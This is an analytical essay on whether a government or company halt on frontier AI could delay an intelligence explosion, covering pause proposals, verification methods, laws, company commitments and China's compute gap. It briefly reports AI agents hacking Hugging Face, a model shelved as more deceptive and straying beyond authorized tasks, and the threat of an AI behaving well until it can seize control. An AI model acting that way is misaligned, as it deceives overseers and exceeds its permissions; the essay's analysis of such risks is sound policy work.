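Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of U.S. flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI was the cause. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

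AI may still have contributed indirectly. Organizations are rushing to fix security flaws that AI has found, and rushed fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such fixes for the National Security Agency's outage. But this is a reason for more careful fixes, and perhaps for more defensive AI. No government had responded by limiting frontier development as of early December.

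### Is opposition to data centers opposition to AI?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent think development is too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither question measured what people would give up to prevent such a threat, and someone who wants slower progress may not want a halt.

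Data centers have met more effective resistance. Arshad reports that on November 3 voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Much of the opposition concerns electricity bills. Cornell University researchers estimated that data centers raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20 percent in part of California in 2025. Across four grids, data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

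In a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area, but that figure doesn't measure support for a halt to AI. A town that rejects a data center can go on using AI that runs elsewhere, and some opponents would drop their objections if the company offered to pay the full cost of the data center's power. Neither arrangement would help someone who fears superintelligence, which would be just as dangerous if a company built it in the next county.

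The two groups could still help each other, because a limit on data centers restricts compute whatever the reason for it. New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on data center permits in the summer, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Such measures are also easy to enforce because large buildings are hard to hide. But the November measures covered only a few dozen places in a country with more than 3,000 counties. Even a nationwide freeze on construction would leave existing sites running, and better chips could raise their compute by up to 40 percent a year.

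### Could job losses succeed where accidents fail?

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, expect unemployment to be a stronger trigger for a halt than accidents. Millions of lost jobs are harder for companies to explain away than an accident, which they can present as a glitch they have fixed. Unions already have members in many countries and could demand a ban together. The job losses would have to be sudden, because if they were gradual, workers might blame themselves and governments could calm them with small concessions.

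In a reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the effect would last. They know of no good example in which fear of labor unrest led to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline, but that is a very small success. Unemployed Americans also have little influence over Chinese policy, and AI will be harder to give up once an economy depends on it.

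### Could a disaster speed up the race?

A frightening event can make governments compete harder. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Americans feared that nuclear weapons in orbit would come next. The essay *Warning shots* describes the launch as the warning that set off the space race. A successful attack by a rival's AI-controlled drones could have the same effect, because other armies would want their own.

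*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why even a fear of AI itself might not slow a race. Two countries compete to deploy advanced AI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and brings a benefit V, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each country D. If the country that comes second gets none of the benefit, the expected payoffs are:

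First country: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second country: −(1 − π)D

Each country wants to be first if the first payoff is larger than the second. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out and the condition becomes V > I/π. A warning that convinces both governments that D is ten times larger than they thought therefore doesn't change whether either country wants to be first.

The warning can backfire if each government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose that I is 1, and that a government gives its own AI a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 percent. If D is 0, the government wants to be first when V is above 1.67. If D is 5, that threshold falls to 0.83, because the government has a stronger reason to keep its rival from deploying.

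These results assume that the other country will deploy if the first one waits. If a disaster made both governments willing to accept an agreement that each could verify, waiting would reduce the danger, and D would matter again. A disaster could also lower their estimate of π, which would raise the threshold I/π, but that would make little difference if they expected the benefit to be hundreds of times the cost.

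### Would a warning come in time?

Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem with relying on accidents is that there may be no serious warning. An AI system that intended to take control might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. People would be able to dismiss any AI that was too weak to succeed. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against the next attack.

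A fast explosion leaves less time to act on any warnings. Suppose that serious AI disasters happen at a rate of 10 percent a year, and that a government needs two years to pass a law and begin enforcing it. If an explosion is ten years away, a disaster has to happen within eight years for the law to take effect in time, and the chance of that is 55 percent. If an explosion is three years away, the disaster has to happen within one year, and the chance is about 10 percent. The chances could be higher, because disasters may become more frequent as AI becomes more capable, and governments can sometimes act faster, as they did with June's export controls, which took much less than two years. But a government that can act in weeks still has to decide to stop frontier development, and in June it had to deal with only two models.

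Some people think a halt wouldn't require a disaster. An essay in the newsletter The Real AI, also called *Warning shots*, argues that politicians could wait for accidents in other industries before acting because their own lives were rarely at risk. It says advanced AI could kill them too, so once they understand this they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before anyone had exploded one. The comparison supports the claim that leaders can respond to a danger they have never seen. But the United States responded by building the bomb, the Soviet Union followed, and they made tens of thousands of warheads although both said they wanted complete disarmament.

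## What halts have been proposed, and how likely are they?

Proposals to hold back AI range from a two-week wait inside one company to a worldwide ban with no end date. Some would stop the training of more powerful models, and some would also stop research on better methods. Others would only keep new models from helping to build their successors. Nearly all of these measures would be temporary, because even the strictest include conditions for resuming development.

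### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, but no leading laboratory paused and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced a new AI company that July.

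In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The signers would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. The prohibition would be hard to enforce because it applies to a result rather than an activity. Nobody knows beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence, so an inspector would not know which one to stop.

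Researchers at MIRI filled in many of the missing details a month later, in a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, along with research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. Without the ban on research, better algorithms would undermine the limit on training. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two years and seven months.

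"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, had 1,324 signers by Willison's (2026) count, all of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI supported the idea but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future".

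In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much stronger model (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). During that time, the company could not use the model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

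The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research slowly, and only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. A few months' delay could be very useful if Amodei is right that careful companies can make AI safe fairly soon, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved if safety takes as long as Lifland expects.

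### What would a working halt need?

A working halt needs a clear definition of what it forbids, a way to detect and penalize violations, and a rule for ending it. The proposals differ most in how much of this they specify.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Calls for a verifiable pause but gives no method |
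| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Until it is safe and has public support | Silent |
| MIRI's draft | Training above a compute limit, and some research | Until development can proceed safely | Chip tracking and inspections |
| Pacing the Frontier | Nothing yet | Silent | Asks for work on methods |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days per model, perhaps longer | Outside evaluators inside each company |

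*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts ways of slowing AI into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress a company may make at a time. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but Leicht thinks companies could easily game a limit on it.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. A looser rule would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. To keep companies from disguising other work as safety research, auditors would make them publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent.

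Another of their rules would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Their preferred long-term system would cap the risk itself, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. That cap would still allow an 11 percent chance over a year, and assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody can measure directly.

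OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that this would help but that companies could cheat. For instance, a company might train a model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

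### How could inspectors detect a violation?

A chip registry is feasible because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Each chip would get a serial number at the factory, and its owner would have to report its location and buyer. Inspectors could then visit data centers and ask to see chips chosen at random. If an owner had secretly moved 1 percent of its chips, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

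A secret project would be hard to find from its electricity use alone. Ten thousand H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about four months while drawing 15 megawatts, no more than a large factory. Only 100 chips would be needed to perform 10^24 operations in the same time. MIRI's draft therefore covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations.

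Counting chips does not show what they are used for, and a company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained. The developer would give a record of its training runs to inspectors, who would repeat parts of the training to check the record against the snapshots. Research on new methods is much harder to police, because a small team can do some of it with few chips.

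A waiting period needs different checks, because training remains legal. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that companies send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model. The hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, lets the auditor identify the version without receiving the model. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. It could keep training the model in the meantime, because a ban on training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions and would create an overhang.

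The hash shows when the wait began, but not whether researchers are secretly using a version the company never registered. Evaluators with access to the company's internal systems could look for unregistered versions. They would also have to judge whether a model is enough of an improvement to need a wait. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. annawang does not say how large the penalty would be, but it would have to be large because a few months' lead could be worth billions of dollars.

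MIRI's draft would let member countries take protective action against a violator. Between nuclear powers, such action could lead to the kind of sabotage MAIM relies on.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

A company can continue its research during a 60-day wait by using its previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such a wait in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland used the project's modeling to estimate delays to earlier milestones.

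| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

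The six-week delay has a small effect because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the next model benefits from them when training starts. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every generation and reduces the help AI gives researchers.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach extremely dangerous capabilities, as he supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one. In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not achieve this.

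The AI Futures Project's 15 percent cap on compute for improving capabilities would come closer, with an estimated delay of about a year. None of these delays is long enough to make an intelligence explosion miss Chalmers's deadlines.

### Could any current law stop a training run?

In early December 2026, none of the main American bills or international declarations could legally stop a training run, because the bills had not passed and the declarations were voluntary.

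The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require licensed outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. An assessment could give officials a reason to intervene, but it would not by itself stop a training run. The AI Kill Switch Act, also only a bill, would go further by providing for shutdown orders.

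Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government a narrow power to block a model's release or use. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The expected harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

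This would be a poor way to stop a training run, since officials could rarely prove that an unfinished model was about to kill people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users. The draft would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode thinks this could make it harder to get a court order restricting development. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state law.

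In his November essay, Amodei supports much stronger powers. He wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, and he would generally let states pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about the states. Such a law could stop a training run, but Amodei's essay only outlines it.

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026)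 points out that the accord creates no binding rules.

International efforts are at an even earlier stage. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed.

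### What have developers promised, and what have they stopped?

AI companies can halt development without a law, and some have promised to do so under certain conditions. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. According to TIME, Anthropic replaced this in February 2026 with a weaker promise to delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

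OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development if a model reaches a "critical" level of capability before the company has worked out adequate safeguards. But it lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition can therefore weaken OpenAI's commitments when a halt would hurt the company most.

Companies have nevertheless interrupted their work. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more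 than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work. Anthropic has also adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Meeting the threshold therefore led to a brief wait rather than a halt.

Other decisions have affected only releases. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. But OpenAI kept developing models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

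Withholding a model from release protects the public from its misuse but may do little to slow an intelligence explosion, because the company can still use the model for its own research. It could even speed up research if compute that would have served customers goes to experiments instead. Delaying internal use is more relevant. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has paused general releases and has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

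### How likely is each kind of halt?

Forecasts of AI progress, including the AI Futures Project's, often set aside the possibility of a halt. Leicht expects the United States to try to slow AI "at some point in the near future", though he gives no date or probability. He thinks both Congress and the executive branch could be willing to do so very soon, even without an agreement with China.

"Will there be a pause?" is too vague to forecast, because OpenAI's interruption in July might already count. The table uses narrower questions, and its percentages are rough judgments based on the political record, not the results of a survey or model.

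| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Before 2029, will American law require leading developers to wait at least 60 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones? | 20% |
| Before 2029, will the American government make all leading developers stop improving frontier models for at least six months? | 8% |
| Before 2031, will an agreement take effect in which the United States and China ban the training of more capable models and accept inspections? | 2% |

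Short voluntary delays have already happened and will probably happen again. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In June, a skeptic quoted in Scientific American had thought that Musk "would never slow down". The three leaders' support makes a legal waiting period more plausible, since the law would bind their competitors too.

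Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026). But any strict law would have to survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Amodei's proposals have also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate AI before the election, but *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) warned even then that the process might not be quick.

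A national moratorium has much less support. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It also cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but guardrails need not include a halt. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI’s Economic Reckoning* that by July a moratorium on data centers was becoming a mainstream idea among House Democrats. Such a moratorium would limit future compute without stopping research at existing sites.

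The 8 percent estimate combines two routes to a halt. The first assumes a 20 percent chance that Congress creates a power to block training before 2029, and a 20 percent chance that the government then uses it against the whole industry for six months, which together give 4 percent. The executive branch might also act without Congress, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, and this adds about another 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues think the government could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. A deadly AI disaster would raise the estimate, perhaps by a lot.

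A global ban would need the agreement of the United States and China, whose governments currently treat AI as a contest between them. Amodei praises the White House for establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a small step toward cooperation, but it requires neither country to give anything up. If there is a 10 percent chance that both governments come to want a ban, a 30 percent chance that they then agree on inspections, and a 70 percent chance that the agreement takes effect before 2031, the chance of a ban by then is about 2 percent. A ban might also come too late. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

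## Does a halt by one country or company only move the explosion elsewhere?

The United States could halt without China's agreement, but China could then carry on alone. Chalmers found a consensus among cadets and staff at West Point that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. He adds in a footnote that, by this reasoning, the government would see AI+ as risky but Chinese AI+ as far riskier.

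The West Point argument is about who builds AI+ first, which is a different matter from when anyone does. If an American halt meant that China built AI+ ten years later than the United States would have, the cadets would still have their reason not to halt, but the halt would have delayed an explosion by a decade. The claim that a halt only moves the explosion elsewhere, here called the relocation argument, needs four premises:

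1. Somebody else is able to bring about an explosion.
2. They are willing to.
3. They are close behind the leader.
4. The leader's halt does not slow them down.

A halt by the leader prevents an intelligence explosion for as long as nobody else is able and willing to start one. If somebody else is, the length of the delay depends on how far behind they are and how fast they can progress without the leader.

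### How far behind is China?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the American government's testing center, CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

The American lead seemed to shrink in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a widely used comparison of chatbots and cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead, assumed to be six to 12 months, might have collapsed. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did much worse than leading US models when CAISI tested its ability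 to exploit security flaws, though the score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

By autumn, reports conflicted on whether China was closing its AI gap with the US. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A percentage is hard to convert into months, because even a fairly old model can score within a few points of the best one on a test that both have nearly solved. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

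Four to nine months therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the gap for released models. The gap could be larger for models that companies keep for their own research. Those models matter more for an explosion, and outsiders cannot test them.

### Does China have enough compute?

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips.

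Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count and measure its cooling units, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which Huawei chips would fill them. They concluded that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Only two other Chinese sites they reviewed seemed likely to match Horinger.

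Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

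These comparisons show why China is behind, but they are less useful for predicting what would follow an American halt. Once the leader has stopped, the follower only needs enough compute to finish, however much the leader owns. According to Anthropic's Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 81,000 H100s could perform that many in about two weeks at full speed, or in five weeks at a more realistic 40 percent. Horinger alone could therefore handle such a training run. China's difficulty would be finding enough compute for experiments, which use most of a leading company's research compute. A chip shortage would probably slow a Chinese project a great deal without making it impossible.

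### What does China get from the leader?

An American halt would also remove some of the help Chinese developers get from American AI. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current gap matters less than the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, based on China's own chips, data and talent, and a part that comes from the United States, including smuggled chips, espionage, staff who return to China, training tasks bought from American suppliers, and help from American models.

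They pay particular attention to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found Chinese organizations using increasingly sophisticated ways to distill leading American models.

Distillation helps a follower catch up, but it is much less useful for getting ahead. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling their existing ones, Chinese developers could keep distilling those models until they caught up. After that, they would have to find new methods themselves, so a halt might hardly slow them at first but slow them a lot later.

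China would keep some of its advantages. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so they can build on each other's work, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, thinks this openness lets them innovate close to the frontier despite their limited compute. American papers that are already published would also remain available. Developers everywhere can use published weights, so a country with little AI research of its own could start from the best open models. Since January 2026 these have been only four months behind the best closed models on average, by Epoch AI's measure.

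### A leader and a follower

Suppose that, if nothing changes, the leader is 12 months from an explosion and the follower is 18 months from one. If the leader stops for good and the follower works at a fraction v of its former speed, the follower gets there in 18/v months. The halt then delays the explosion by

18/v − 12 months.

If the follower is unaffected, v is 1 and the delay is six months, the same as the original gap. If losing the leader's help halves the follower's speed, the delay is 24 months.

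| What happens to the follower | Months until the explosion | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 18 | 6 months |
| Full speed until it reaches the leader's present level, then half speed | 30 | 18 months |
| Half speed from the start | 36 | 24 months |
| Quarter speed, because it also loses foreign chips | 72 | 5 years |
| One and a half times its old speed, because it gets the leader's chips | 12 | None |

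In the second row, the follower is assumed to learn from American models until it catches up. Catching up takes six months, and the remaining 12 months of work take the follower 24 months.

Moonshot's own forecast gives some support to the case in which the leader also blocks chip exports. The company usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would roughly halve its speed. If losing American models and research halved it again, the company would work at a quarter of its old speed, as in the table. But the time between releases is only a rough measure of progress, and the effects of the two losses might overlap.

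A complete block would also be difficult. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, yet Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Tighter controls would stop future deliveries but would not remove the chips China already has.

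The last row of the table shows the danger of halting without export controls. If American companies stopped buying chips for frontier research, Nvidia would have a strong reason to look for customers elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A follower that became 50 percent faster would reach an explosion at the same time as the leader would have without the halt, so the halt would cause no delay.

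Chalmers allows decades for each step, so even the five-year delay would fit within his timeline. A halt by one country cannot block an explosion for long enough to count as a defeater unless everyone else remains unable or unwilling to continue.

One comparison is the American limit on stem cell research, whose effects economists have measured. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, found that American research in the field then fell 35 to 40 percent below the level expected without the restriction, but mostly between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities, and those with foreign partners, led the recovery.

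The restriction on stem cell research slowed the work for about two years, until scientists found other funding and other places to work. A ban on frontier AI would be harder to get around than the stem cell policy, which left private funding legal. But a rival country would have a much stronger reason to take over AI research than anyone had to take over stem cell research.

### Is anyone else trying?

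The relocation argument assumes that some other country wants far more capable AI enough to keep developing it alone. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy rather than to reach artificial general intelligence (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*).

If Chan is right, an American halt might leave nobody racing toward an intelligence explosion, at least for a while. But companies could still cause one without their government making it a goal, since better coding agents are useful to ordinary businesses and also speed up AI research. Policymakers could also change their minds. If the United States stopped because its officials believed that superintelligence would decide who rules the world, they would be showing every other government how valuable they thought it was.

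*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments already see AI as a route to military dominance, and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change this. But a country that had halted could still threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any rival that continued, which is the threat behind the paper's idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The rival might therefore not be able to continue unhindered.

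### When a single company stops

When one company halts, its work is easier to replace than when a whole country halts, because rivals in the same country work under the same laws and can hire in the same cities. The company's researchers can move to those rivals within months and take what they know with them, and investors can fund a competitor instead.

If one company halts, another developer could also end up using its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute through long-term contracts. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and they could rent out any chips that a halted company gave up. AI developers already rent compute to competitors. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceXAI, which builds its own AI models.

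Suppose the leading company is 12 months from an explosion and its closest rival is 14. If the leader stops and nothing else changes, the explosion comes two months later. If the rival hires enough of the leader's staff and rents enough of its chips to work a sixth faster, it finishes in 12 months and the halt causes no delay. If the rival works a quarter faster, the explosion comes more than three weeks earlier than it would have without the halt.

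The company could reduce this effect by moving researchers to safety work instead of dismissing them, and by continuing to pay for its chips and using them to serve customers. This would be expensive, and the company would have to fund it with models that were falling behind. A law that stopped all American developers at once would avoid the problem, since staff and chips could not simply move to an American rival that was still developing stronger models.

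### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model that helps explain why stopping alone is unattractive. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

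A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

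s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent.

In the model, some team always builds the AI, so a team that drops out can change the risk of disaster but cannot stop the AI from being built. If one of five teams leaves, the risk falls only from 80 to 75 percent. If one of two teams leaves, the remaining team no longer has to hurry and can take every precaution.

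The effect of a halt also depends on which team stops. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. If three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.3 and the enmity is 1, the leader is 0.6 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader stops, the next team is only 0.1 ahead of its rival, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. A halt by a careful leader could therefore make the remaining race closer and more dangerous.

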